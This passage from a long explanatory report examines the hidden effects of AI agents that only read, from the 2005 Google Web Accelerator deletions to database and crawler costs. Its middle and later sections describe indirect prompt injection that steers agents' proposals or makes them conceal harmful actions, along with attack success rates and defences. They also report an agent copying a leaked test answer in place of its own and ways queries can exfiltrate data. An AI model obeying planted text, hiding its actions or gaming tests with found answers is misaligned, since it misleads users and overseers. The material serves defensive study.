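Such a gate would stop much harmless reading, because many sites use POST for searches. According to InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026), a GET request has to carry its search filters in the web address, where they run into length limits and end up in server logs. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026), which the IETF published in June 2026, defines a request that avoids these problems. It can carry a long search as POST does but is safe like GET. As sites adopt it, a gate based on methods could let more searches through.

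The gate would also let through any GET request that does more than read. Under the current standard, a site with addresses like "page?do=delete" must not delete anything in response to a GET, but not every site has followed that rule.

### The Google Web Accelerator

On 4 May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that people installed to make browsing faster. It worked partly by fetching the pages behind the links on the user's screen before she clicked any of them.

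In the same week, the software company 37signals launched a personal organiser called Backpack. By Thursday, a few users were reporting that their pages had disappeared. The company's Jason Fried (2005) explained in *Google Web Accelerator* that Backpack's "delete" commands were ordinary links, so a program that fetched every link on a page also triggered the deletions.

Backpack asked users to confirm a deletion, using a small script that ran in the browser when a person clicked the link. Google's accelerator requested the link's address without running the script, so the question never appeared and the accelerator bypassed an approval gate, which nobody at Google had intended.

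Search engines had followed links for years without causing this trouble on private pages, because they could not log in. The accelerator ran on the user's own computer and could follow the links she saw after logging in.

*Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* (Hicks, 2005) also reported deletions in Basecamp, another 37signals product. 37signals blocked the accelerator within 30 minutes of working out the cause. Mike Rumble, a web programmer in Britain, could not use his email because the accelerator seemed to follow the sign-out link each time he signed in. A reader of Fried's post lost sales leads from a company database.

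Google had taken some precautions. The accelerator skipped encrypted pages, such as those of banks. Marissa Mayer, then Google's director of consumer web products, told Hicks that it also skipped links with a question mark in the address, because sites usually put one in links that perform actions such as deletion. She conceded that this assumption might be wrong.

The cause was unclear at first. Google's help page seemed to indicate that the accelerator fetched only links that a site had marked for this, and one reader who tried it on pages with "delete" links lost nothing. Another reader suggested that Google was showing people copies of each other's pages, so they clicked on other people's links. Google confirmed that up to five sites had shown users pages under other people's names, but Mayer said that those users were not logged in as the other people and could not act for them. 37signals'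 explanation fits the reports better, particularly Rumble's.

### Who was to blame

Under the standard at the time, GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve. Many of Fried's readers thought this settled the matter. One of them, Ryan Tomayko, compared deleting through GET to building a site that works in only one company's browser, since both are convenient until someone arrives with different software. Fried accepted that deletions should technically use buttons, which can send a POST.

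David Heinemeier Hansson, a programmer at 37signals, replied that "should not" allows exceptions for good reasons, and that many developers had thought a login justified one because it kept automated programs out. He thought Google had ignored how people actually built websites.

In *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, Willison (2005) first supported this argument with the IETF's definition of "SHOULD NOT", which permits exceptions after careful thought. He then changed his mind because, even without the accelerator, a malicious web page could make a logged-in visitor's browser send the delete request, so the login had never protected these links very well. He later learned that switching to POST does not stop such attacks either.

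Bicking, in *GWA and RFC 2616*, still blamed Google. He agreed that users were not accountable for effects they had not requested, but did not see how that made the website accountable under the standard rather than the accelerator. Robots had always collected pages, but the accelerator did so while passing for a human user, in places where site owners had deliberately kept robots out. Bicking also pointed out that Mozilla's browser already fetched pages in advance without causing such problems, because it mostly followed links that sites had marked.

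The current standard supports Google's position on the deletions, since it makes the site owner responsible for disabling them. Bicking's other example, web-based email, is harder to dismiss. Opening a message marks it as read, and hardly anyone would want to submit a form to open each one. Some useful websites will therefore always change a little when somebody reads them.

The warning had little effect. In *Google at it again*, Bicking complained that a later version of the accelerator still followed such links and had made the problems worse. Nottingham (2005), in *Prefetching (again)*, recalled a similar controversy from the late 1990s, when one company sold a device that fetched pages in advance. After a lot of experience, people in the field concluded that prefetching wasn't worth the overhead for conventional shared caches.

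An agent that works in a user's logged-in browser is in much the same position as the accelerator. Its big advantage is that it can read the words "delete this" and leave the link alone. It also opens only a few links that look useful, whereas the accelerator fetched links indiscriminately. But the accelerator skipped encrypted pages, where most personal accounts are, and an agent normally does not. Some agents also have a tool that fetches an address without displaying the page. If that tool uses the user's login, it can miss a confirmation question, as the accelerator did.

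The wording of a link may not help either, for example if the link is only an icon. It is safer for an agent to read public pages without a login, as Magentic-UI's fresh browser does by default. If the agent needs a login, the user could give it a separate account that can't delete anything.

### Read-only databases

Databases can refuse changes outright, so "read-only" should be a stronger guarantee there than on the web. PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, lets a user declare a *transaction*, a group of commands that succeed or fail together, to be read-only. According to PostgreSQL's manual page *SET TRANSACTION*, a read-only transaction cannot add, change or delete rows in permanent tables. It also cannot create, remove or empty tables, or change who has access to them.

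But the manual adds that this is a "high-level notion of read-only" and does not prevent all writing to disk. According to a note for programmers in PostgreSQL's *utility.h*, a command is acceptable in a read-only transaction if it would not affect the output of pg_dump, a program that exports the database's contents. Such a transaction can therefore fill temporary tables, rebuild an index or clear out the remains of deleted rows.

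In *Read-only transactions*, Peter Eisentraut proposed the feature with a list of forbidden commands that included some of this housekeeping. Tom Lane objected that such commands don't logically change any data, and Eisentraut agreed to allow them.

PostgreSQL's read-only check permits ALTER SYSTEM, which changes the server's settings by writing to a file. The manual lists all ALTER commands as forbidden, but according to a comment in PostgreSQL's *utility.c File Reference*, this one "surprisingly" passes every test for being read-only. Normally only an administrator can run it, so an agent with an ordinary login could not. PostgreSQL's *Fix problems with "read only query" checks* also lists six kinds of command that the check mistakenly allowed, although other checks usually caught them.

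A more practical weakness is that read-only is often just a default setting, which any transaction can override. An agent that writes its own database commands could start its next transaction as read/write. It still couldn't change data if its login lacked permission to do so.

Reading can also cancel somebody else's work. In a strict mode called *serializable*, PostgreSQL guarantees that the result is the same as if all transactions had run one at a time. Suppose a laboratory keeps its orders by month:

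1. A colleague's program looks up the current month, finds that it is March, and prepares to record an order under March.
2. Before it saves the order, the office manager closes March and opens April. This causes no conflict, because the order could have come first and the closing second.
3. An agent sees that March is closed and adds up the March orders, without the colleague's.

If the database now saved the order under March, no sequence of the three transactions would be consistent. The colleague's order must come before the closing, because her program read March as still open. The closing must come before the agent's total, and the total must come before the order, which it left out. PostgreSQL therefore has to cancel one of the transactions. If the manager and the agent have both finished, it can only cancel the colleague's, which would have gone through without the agent's read.

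The colleague can usually try again. The agent can avoid contributing to a cancellation by asking for a *deferrable* transaction, which may have to wait at the start. Serializable mode is not PostgreSQL's default, and many databases never use it.

Heavy queries are a more common problem. Searching a large table can occupy the disk and processor for minutes and slow down other people's queries. Some cloud databases also charge by the amount of data a query scans. At an assumed $5 per terabyte, a query that scans ten terabytes costs $50, even if it returns a single row. An agent that tries 40 versions of that query spends $2,000 without changing the table.

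An agent can often predict when a query will put a heavy load on the database. PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command estimates how much work a query will take without running it, but the similar-looking EXPLAIN ANALYZE does run it. An administrator can also limit how long each query may run, which works even if the agent doesn't check first.

### Crawlers and agents

Jacob Harris, a reader of Fried's post, thought the accelerator could hurt even sites that followed the standard, because it multiplied the number of pages each user requested. AI companies have since caused a similar problem on a much larger scale with *crawlers*, programs that follow links and copy what they find for use in training models.

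In April 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used to download its images, videos and other files had grown by 50% since January 2024. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* attributes the increase to crawlers gathering training data. *Robots all the way down*, by jsr6720, quotes the Foundation's post as saying that bots account for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. On those figures, a page view by a bot generates roughly three and a half times as much expensive traffic as one by a person.

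In slides presented later in 2025, Wikimedia repeated the 65% figure and explained the difference. Wikimedia has two main data centres and five smaller centres that hold copies of pages for readers. People tend to want the same pages, so a copy is often available. Crawlers visit any address they find, including pages that hardly anyone reads, so their requests more often go on to the main data centres, where answering them takes more resources.

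Crawler traffic leaves less capacity for surges of human readers, as when the Catholic Church announced a new pope in May 2025. The Wikimedia Foundation spends significant time and resources on non-human traffic, according to its account reprinted in The Signpost (2025). Its engineers have to block the worst crawlers before they affect readers.

These figures do not separate agents that fetch pages for a user from training crawlers. A crawler tries to copy everything, while an agent opens a few dozen pages to answer a question, often including obscure ones that are unlikely to have a stored copy nearby. Willison (2025) sees no excuse for crawling Wikipedia when it offers its contents as bulk downloads. Those downloads suit a company training a model, but they are impractical for an agent that needs the current version of three articles.

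The load from agents depends mostly on how many people use them this way. Wikimedia serves about 25 billion page views a month, or roughly 830 million a day. If 100,000 people a day each sent an agent to read 40 Wikipedia pages, the agents would add 4 million views, or about half of one percent. If 100 million people did so, the added views would be nearly five times Wikimedia's present traffic. Even 4 million views a day might overload a small scientific database without spare data centres.

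Agents can reduce the load by keeping copies of pages they have already opened and by pausing between requests. Even so, a site that blocks crawlers may also block agents if it cannot distinguish between them.

### Everyday traces

Most effects of reading are much smaller. Gruber (2005) complained that the accelerator would ruin sites' visitor statistics by counting pages that nobody had looked at. An agent that opens 40 pages and uses two has a similar effect on view counts. A server may also update a record's last-opened time. *Method Semantics*, a teaching page by jepemo, counts this as compatible with a safe request.

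Such traces matter when people rely on them. If a laboratory archives files that nobody has opened for two years, an agent that opens every file to find one result will make them all look recently used.

An agent can cause worse trouble just by reading an email. Suppose a colleague writes to the scientist with the dead cells, "I'll take the last March vial on Monday unless you object." Her agent opens the message while searching for something else, which marks it as read and sends the colleague a read receipt. She misses the message, and the colleague interprets her silence as agreement and takes the vial on Monday. A commenter on Bicking's post pointed out that some mail programs download messages without marking them as read, and an agent could do the same.

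### Size, reversibility and foresight

The entries in this table are judgments about typical cases.

| Effect of reading | Usual size | Can it be undone? | Could the reader have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new line in a server's log | Negligible | Seldom worth trying | Yes |
| A higher view count | Negligible | Yes, if the site can filter out bots | Yes |
| A new "last opened" date | Usually negligible | Only if someone kept the old date | Usually |
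| A message marked as read | Small, occasionally serious | Yes, if the owner notices in time | Yes |
| A charge to an advertiser | Small | By a refund | Yes, if the advertisement has a label |
| The user signed out | Small | Yes, by signing in again | Usually, from the link's wording |
| A colleague's transaction cancelled | Small | Yes, by running it again | Hardly ever |
| A slow or expensive query | Small to large | The delay ends, but the bill remains | Often, from an estimate |
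| Load on a website | Tiny for each agent, large in total | The load ends, but the costs remain | By developers more than by a single agent |
| Something deleted through a link | Large | Only from a backup | Sometimes, from the link's wording |

Developers and administrators can limit server load by capping the number of requests an agent makes and the amount it spends. Judging each request separately would do little, because no single page view is worth refusing.

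Some people could foresee the deletions much more easily than others. Backpack's users had no reason to think that a program meant to speed up browsing would erase their pages. But Bicking, an experienced web programmer, wrote that he thought of the danger as soon as he first heard about fetching pages in advance.

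## Can what an agent reads change what it proposes?

A language model receives its user's request and the pages it opens as a single sequence of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions and which are only material to work on. Someone who writes a page can therefore include text that the model treats as an instruction, which is called *prompt injection*. It is *indirect* when the attacker does not interact with the agent and only leaves text where an agent will find it. According to the blog SuperAlign, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully solve the problem inside the models, because current designs cannot reliably separate data from instructions.

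Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that the same email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim.

### A bad proposal from permitted steps

An approval gate works well against the crude form of this attack. If planted text makes an agent try to pay a stranger, the user sees a request for a payment she never wanted and refuses it. But the agent also writes the requests and chooses the supporting evidence.

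Suppose the scientist with the dead cells refuses to give up the last March vial, and her agent goes back to reading about the serum. It finds a rival supplier's page containing text written for AI readers, which leads it to treat the new lot as contaminated. The agent proposes throwing the serum away and ordering from the rival, citing the page and a genuine paper on how bad serum kills cells. It has only searched and read, which it was free to do. Unlike someone trying to check Yudkowsky's DNA sequence, the scientist understands the proposal completely, but that doesn't help her much when the evidence comes from the same page as the idea. Good's theorem doesn't help either, because it assumes that the reader draws the right conclusions from what she finds, and the agent has treated an advertisement as a test result.

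Planted text can also make an agent leave something out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text in a marketing email leads the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. An approval gate might not have stopped this, since few people would want to approve every message an agent marks as read.

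### How often the attacks work

That scenario comes from a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. A program checked the actions and a language model judged the answers. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

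Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those it also passed the test for hiding it. Most agent software records every step, but Dziemian and colleagues think these records are too long and complicated for people to check effectively.

The attackers had advantages that a real attacker would usually lack, since they could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they were trying to cause. But a real attacker may not need to know which model will read the page, because attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

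Gray Swan has since built a test from attacks in its contests. Anthropic published results from two versions of it in its July and September system cards. Each percentage is the chance that an attacker succeeds within the given number of attempts.

| Model | Version of the test | One attempt | Fifteen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July, 1,130 attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July, 1,130 attacks | 3.1% | 20.0% |
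| Claude Opus 5 | September, 1,804 attacks | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September, 1,804 attacks | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Opus 5 looks more than twice as vulnerable in September, probably because the attacks had changed. In the same version, the most resistant model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% within fifteen attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without their special protections against prompt injection, while the other developers' models may have had such protections.

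Most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 happened when it was operating a computer through the screen. Attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time in that setting, 0.3% of the time in coding, and never when the model worked through tools such as a search function. This is reassuring for an agent that mostly queries databases. But at a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, a planted page that a thousand agents open would still steer about one of them, and at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1%, it would steer about 31.

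Anthropic warned in its July card that fixed tests can give false reassurance, because a model that resists known attacks may still fail against new ones. So it also used an automated attacker that refines its attacks, with 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 worked, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. A scanner that inspects incoming text before the model acts on it reduced these figures to 0.18% of attempts and four scenarios. In a separate test of web browsing, professional attackers succeeded in 3.7% of attempts without protections, and in none when Anthropic combined the scanner with a second program that blocks dangerous actions.

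An attack success rate of zero may not last long. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent in which no attack succeeded in 720 runs. An independent researcher then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of targeted attempts.

OpenAI's figures are difficult to compare with these. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the score that OpenAI gave its own model in October. This suggests a failure rate of about 3%, but the result depends on which attacks OpenAI used. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had tested an earlier model, GPT-5.5, only against attacks the company already knew about.

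Attacks can also disrupt an agent's ordinary work. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested a mix of old and new models on 40 tasks, found that 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised on average, as judged by a language model. The share of the original task that GPT-4o-mini completed satisfactorily fell from 77.5% to 62.6% when its reading material contained planted text. Successful attacks presumably caused some of that drop, but a failed attack may also distract an agent from what it was looking for.

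These tests mostly count harmful actions, so they provide little evidence about slanted proposals. Success depended on the agent's answer alone in only two of the contest's 41 scenarios. *FrontierBreach*, a test by the security company PromptArmor, includes a task in which the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy, but it measures harms like stolen data and ransomware, not bad recommendations. Attempts to slant proposals could well succeed at a higher rate than the attacks above, since a model trained to refuse suspicious actions may not detect anything suspicious in recommending a different brand of serum.

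### Why OpenAI limits the damage

OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains why. Early attacks could be as simple as adding instructions for AI agents to a Wikipedia article. As models learned to ignore these, attackers moved towards con artists' methods, such as a believable work email that refers to a recent meeting and claims the assistant already has permission. One such email, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked half the time in testing.

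Some companies put a filter between the agent and the outside world to identify malicious text. OpenAI says that such filters usually miss the more developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. Anthropic's scanner did considerably better in tests that Anthropic ran itself, using attacks it had chosen.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, who will believe a few of them, so the company limits how much any customer can get back. An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and something harmful for it to do, and OpenAI likewise tries to restrict the harmful actions. If ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, software either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks her to confirm.

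An approval gate follows the same principle, but the attacker can still use the agent to persuade the user. A refund limit works even when the worker believes the lie. The scientist could similarly limit how much she can lose from a single approval, for example with a rule that the agent may never use up the last of anything, however good its reasons seem.

### Errors without an attacker

An agent can be misled even when nobody has planted anything. An agent that found only the 2025 preprint on Robin would repeat its inflated figure for ripasudil, which the version in *Nature* greatly reduced. The preprint is a genuine scientific paper and contains no instructions, so a prompt-injection filter would have nothing to detect.

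Copies are harder to notice. Suppose the agent finds three pages that blame the serum, each from a source that correctly chooses between the serum and the vial 80% of the time. If the three reached their conclusions independently, the serum is about 98.5% likely to be the cause (0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³)). If two of them copied the third, the serum is only 80% likely to be the cause. An agent that counted the copies as independent would see no reason to request an experiment that is right 95% of the time, so the scientist would never receive a proposal.

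An agent can also misuse a good source. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 sometimes cites literature with "only shallow contextual relevance" and overrates the novelty of small variations on existing work. To catch this, a scientist has to read enough of a cited paper to see whether it supports the proposal, not just check that the paper exists.

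### Finding the test answers

Searching can also make an agent look better than it is. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues studied what happens when an agent finds the answers to a test online while taking it. They worked at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and ran the experiments in 2025.

They gave three of Perplexity's search agents the questions from three well-known tests: Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult questions from many subjects), SimpleQA (questions with short factual answers), and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They then checked whether the web addresses each agent retrieved included copies of the test on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. The agents found copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% in SimpleQA, and between 2% and 4% in GPQA. In one case, an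 agent worked out its own answer, saw that the copy gave a different one, and submitted the copy's answer instead.

On Humanity's Last Exam, two agents were more accurate on the questions whose answers they had found, one by over 10 percentage points and the other by over 20. Those questions might have been easier, but when Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again, accuracy fell by about 15 points.

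A 15-point drop on 3.4% of questions lowers the overall score by about half a point. That could decide a close ranking, but it is small compared with the effect of searching, which roughly tripled one agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam. The true effect of leaked answers is probably larger than half a point, because the check covered only Hugging Face pages with the test's name in the address. When the agents could search only pages from before each test's release, their scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell, but stayed well above their scores without search. This drop may reflect the loss of useful pages as well as pages containing answers.

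Blocking the known copies does not solve the problem for long. The official versions of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA were already behind access controls on Hugging Face, but other users had re-uploaded them. Some of them had also removed the marker string that lets developers keep a test out of their training data. Han and colleagues recommend using several layers of filtering, automatically checking the retrieved text for test questions, and publishing the agents' full records.

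Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. When it blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, the model still solved eight, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

A score earned by searching therefore reflects both the ability to solve a problem and the ability to find somebody else's solution. Many users will be happy with either. But a laboratory that wants to know how well an agent will handle unanswered questions, such as why a particular set of cells died, should look at tests where the answer isn't online.

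### What the defences cost

Once an agent has read untrusted text, a builder can treat the session as suspect and require approval for more of the agent's later steps. The software around the model has to track this, because the text may already have influenced the model. Microsoft has developed a system called FIDES that uses *information flow control*, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In general, information flow control means that software tracks where data came from and applies fixed rules to it, regardless of what the model concludes.

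In PegasusAI Studio, for example, an agent can normally edit project files without asking. Under such a rule, it would have to ask before every edit once it had looked up an error message on the open web. The user would also have to renew any approval given in advance, such as for a series of experiments, if the agent had since read something untrusted.

But research agents read untrusted text almost immediately. The agent in the cell run began by searching published papers, so its session would have been suspect from the first step. It could have checked the laboratory's own records first, but even those may contain a supplier's leaflet or an email from outside. If the agent saves notes on a suspect page and opens them the next day, the new session must be marked suspect too. The extra approvals make it harder for a steered agent to act, but they don't make its proposals more trustworthy.

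Another defence, one form of the isolation that Dziemian and colleagues recommend, is to separate reading from planning. One model plans the work without seeing any outside pages. A second model reads them and may return only answers in a fixed form, such as a date, a number or a choice from a list. If the answer is a choice among five causes that a paper might support, planted text can produce the wrong choice, but it cannot add an order for serum to the plan.

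The fixed form also excludes anything the planner didn't think to ask about. If a paper mentioned a sixth cause, the reading model couldn't report it. This removes some of the advantage an agent has over a questionnaire. The planner can recover part of it by using each answer to choose the next question, as long as it doesn't trust the answers too much. Anthropic's July card mentions preliminary signs that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from agents working under it without verifying them.

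The builder can also show the approver where each claim came from. For the proposal to replace the serum, the display might look like this:

| Claim | Source | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dead flasks had the new serum | The laboratory's records | Laboratory staff |
| Bad serum can kill this type of cell | A published paper | Its authors, with checks by reviewers |
| Other customers have complained about this lot | Three forum posts with nearly identical wording | Anyone |
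| The lot failed a purity test | A rival supplier's website | The rival |

Seeing this, the scientist would probably call her supplier before throwing anything away. Software should build the table from the record of what the agent opened, because planted text might lead the agent to describe the rival's website as an independent laboratory. However, checking the sources takes her time, and nobody would read the whole table for a proposal like Robin's, which was based on 150 papers.

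The table also cannot show what the agent left out. To look for omissions, she could give the same question to a second agent that has access to the laboratory's records and a few trusted journals but not to the open web. If only the first agent recommends changing suppliers, she knows to look at the web pages that only it read. This roughly doubles the amount of reading, and both agents could still miss the same thing.

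## What does an agent give away when it reads?

To open a page, an agent has to send the site the page's full address, which can include a search term, an email address or the title of a document. To search, it has to send the search engine its query. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses people request.

In the cell run, the agent's searches gave the search engine a record of the laboratory's worries. If the agent then opens the supplier's page about the new lot of serum, the supplier also learns of those worries and may be able to tell which laboratory sent the request.

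| Who | What they can usually see |
|---|---|
| The website | The full address of each page, the time, and the account if the agent has logged in |
| The search engine | The exact wording of each query |
| The operator of the network | Which sites the agent contacts and when, but not which pages |
| The company that runs the agent | Everything, unless the agent runs on the user's own machine |

A read-only login prevents none of this, and neither does a gate that stops only consequential actions.

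### Willison's three conditions

An attacker can exploit these outgoing messages. The programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, set out three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It takes in content that an attacker could have written.
- It can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry the data.

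An agent that only reads can meet all three conditions. The agent in the cell run queried the laboratory's records and opened papers from the web, and each page it opened required a request to an outside server. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even just to load an image, as a way to send data out, so an agent can leak data without permission to send email.

According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, the security company Radware found a flaw in 2025 that could have let attackers steal private information through ChatGPT's research agent, and OpenAI has fixed it.

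Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had reported similar flaws. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could be sent out. But people who combine tools from several sources, as MCP encourages, have no single company to do this for them. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security. The best models now resist more than 95% of attacks in published tests.

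He advises these users to avoid the combination. The scientist could let her agent do all its web reading first, then disconnect it from the web before it opens the laboratory's records. This would have worked for most of the cell run, which began with a literature search. But once the records pointed to the serum, the agent couldn't have gone back to the web to find out whether other customers had complained. It could no longer have used private facts to choose its next outside search, and that ability is a large part of its advantage over a question-answering system.

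### OpenAI's check on links

OpenAI keeps its agents connected but restricts which addresses they may open on their own. If an address was already public, independently of any user's conversation, it is unlikely to contain that user's secrets. The check works like this:

1. A crawler records addresses on the public web, much as a search engine does. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
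2. When an agent is about to open an address, software checks whether the crawler has already recorded that exact address.
3. If it has, the agent opens the page without asking.
4. If it hasn't, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. In that case, the page opens only if the user chooses to go ahead.

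OpenAI gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites, though simpler, isn't enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link to a trusted site can lead to an attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent false alarms, which can train people to click through warnings without thinking.

With this check, even reading can require approval. MCP's labels describe whether a tool changes anything, whereas OpenAI's check concerns whether a request might leak information. The check should rarely interrupt an agent that reads well-known papers. A laboratory agent would probably need approval more often, because a crawler may never have recorded the address of a certificate for one lot of serum, or of a results page in a scientific database.

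The guarantee covers only quiet leaks of a user's data through the address. OpenAI says the guarantee does not ensure that a page's content is trustworthy, that a site won't try to manipulate the user, that a page contains no misleading or harmful instructions, or that browsing is safe in general. An index of known addresses also does little to protect search queries, which are often new text that the search engine must receive to answer.

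### How much the requests could carry

How much information a message can carry depends on how many different messages the sender could have sent. A choice among N possibilities carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. If an agent can write a query of 120 characters and choose each character from 64 symbols, the query carries at most 120 × log₂ 64 = 720 bits. Two hundred such queries carry at most 144,000 bits (18,000 bytes), which is 24,000 characters or around 4,000 English words.

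Suppose the agent can't write free text and can only open addresses from a public index of 10 billion. Each choice carries about 33 bits, so 200 fetches carry at most about 830 bytes.

| What the agent can send | Limit for one request | Limit for 200 requests |
|---|---|---|
| A free query of 120 characters | 720 bits | 18,000 bytes |
| One of 10 billion known addresses | 33 bits | 830 bytes |
| One of 1,000 known addresses | 10 bits | 250 bytes |

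Restricting the agent to known addresses therefore reduces the limit by a factor of about 22. The remaining 830 bytes are too few for a database of patients but more than enough for a password.

These are upper bounds because they assume that an attacker has complete control of the agent and sees every request. For an attacker who sees only the traffic to a site with 1,000 pages, the limit is closer to the last row. The calculation leaves out the timing of requests, which could carry a little more information. The limit is proportional to the number of requests, so capping requests to protect websites from heavy load also reduces how much an agent can leak.

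### What honest queries reveal

An agent can give away private information even when nobody has tampered with it. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,001 chains of questions for *MosaicLeaks*, most of which require an agent to combine a company's synthetic internal documents with web pages. Another language model received only the agent's web queries, in order, and tried to infer what the internal documents contained.

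In one example, the agent searches the web twice for the growth in a company's online traffic in 2020. It finds the figure, 15%, in an internal document, and its next web query is about something else that involves 15%. None of the queries reveals much alone, but an observer who sees all three can guess how fast the company's traffic grew.

Gurung and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in two ways. A run counted as a leak if the observer got at least one private fact fully or partly right.

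| Version of the model | Answered the whole chain correctly | Leaked private information |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained only to succeed at the task | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to succeed and to protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |

Training the model only to succeed made it leak more, partly because it sent about twice as many web queries (7.4 per chain instead of 3.8). The privacy-trained model also searched more than the original, with 5.1 queries per chain, but it worded its queries more carefully and named the company in 16.8% of them, compared with 42.9% for the original. An agent can therefore read widely and still give away little. Telling the original model to avoid leaks reduced the leak rate only to 25.5%, mainly because the model searched the web less.

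Gurung and colleagues call this a stress test that gives something like an upper bound on leakage, because the observer sees every query from a single task and the questions encourage the agent to put private facts into its searches. But a more capable observer can learn more. On a sample of 100 chains, Claude Opus 4.7 found leaks in 14.3% of the privacy-trained model's runs, while the observer used in training found them in 7.3%.

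An observer who can't see an agent's queries may still be able to infer much of what the user asked. People may run an agent on their own computer to keep their work private, but its requests then leave from that computer, so their internet provider can see which sites it contacts. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, found that research agents visit 70 to 140 sites for each question, in rapid bursts that are easy to pick out. From the names of the sites and the timing of the visits, a language model reconstructed users' questions, capturing more than 73% of their purpose and subject matter on a similarity measure the researchers designed.

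A run of visits to clinics, support forums and medical sites can therefore reveal that someone is looking for reproductive health care, even though encryption hides the pages. The method still worked when Jeong and colleagues hid 40% of the visits. They assumed that users had no VPN, which would hide the sites they visit from their internet provider. Sending decoy requests or visiting fewer distinctive sites made the attack 29% less effective on average and hardly affected the agents' answers, though decoys put more load on websites.

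Patent searches can give away a research project. Before Robin's results came out, a search for drugs that block ROCK in dry macular degeneration would have revealed most of the project's idea. A competitor who saw the query could have started tests or tried to file a patent first.

What a trader's agent reads can reveal an intention to buy. Suppose an investment fund wants a million shares of a small company at $20 each, and its agent suddenly opens every report the company has published. If someone notices and the price rises by 1% before the fund buys, the fund pays an extra $200,000. The fund could instead download all companies' reports in bulk and let the agent search the copy. The publisher would then learn only that the fund has the whole collection. However, the copy may not include the latest report.

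### When it hurts to be seen looking

Good's theorem, that free information never lowers the expected payoff of a decision, assumes that looking doesn't change anything the outcome depends on. That condition can fail when other people know that someone has looked, because they may act differently.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1971) showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* that news can destroy an opportunity to share risk. Suppose two farmers each have a crop worth 100, and a flood will ruin one of the crops, with equal chances for each. Before anyone knows which farm will flood, the farmers can agree to split the surviving crop, so each is sure of 50. Once both have seen a forecast of which farm will flood, the farmer with the safe crop won't agree to split it.

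The result is similar if only one farmer reads the forecast but her neighbour knows that she has. He works out that she would offer to share only if her own crop were doomed, so he refuses. She then has an even chance of getting 100 or nothing, which is worse than a certain 50 for anyone who dislikes risk. If she had read the forecast in secret, she would have signed only when her crop was doomed and averaged 75, at her neighbour's expense.

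Being seen to look can also lower the average payoff. *On the Value of Information in a Strategic Conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) studies how information changes the way people play against each other. In a card game of the kind it analyses, Ann guesses whether a hidden card is red or black. Ben hears her guess and then makes his own. If they guess the same colour, each gets 2. If they differ, whoever is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

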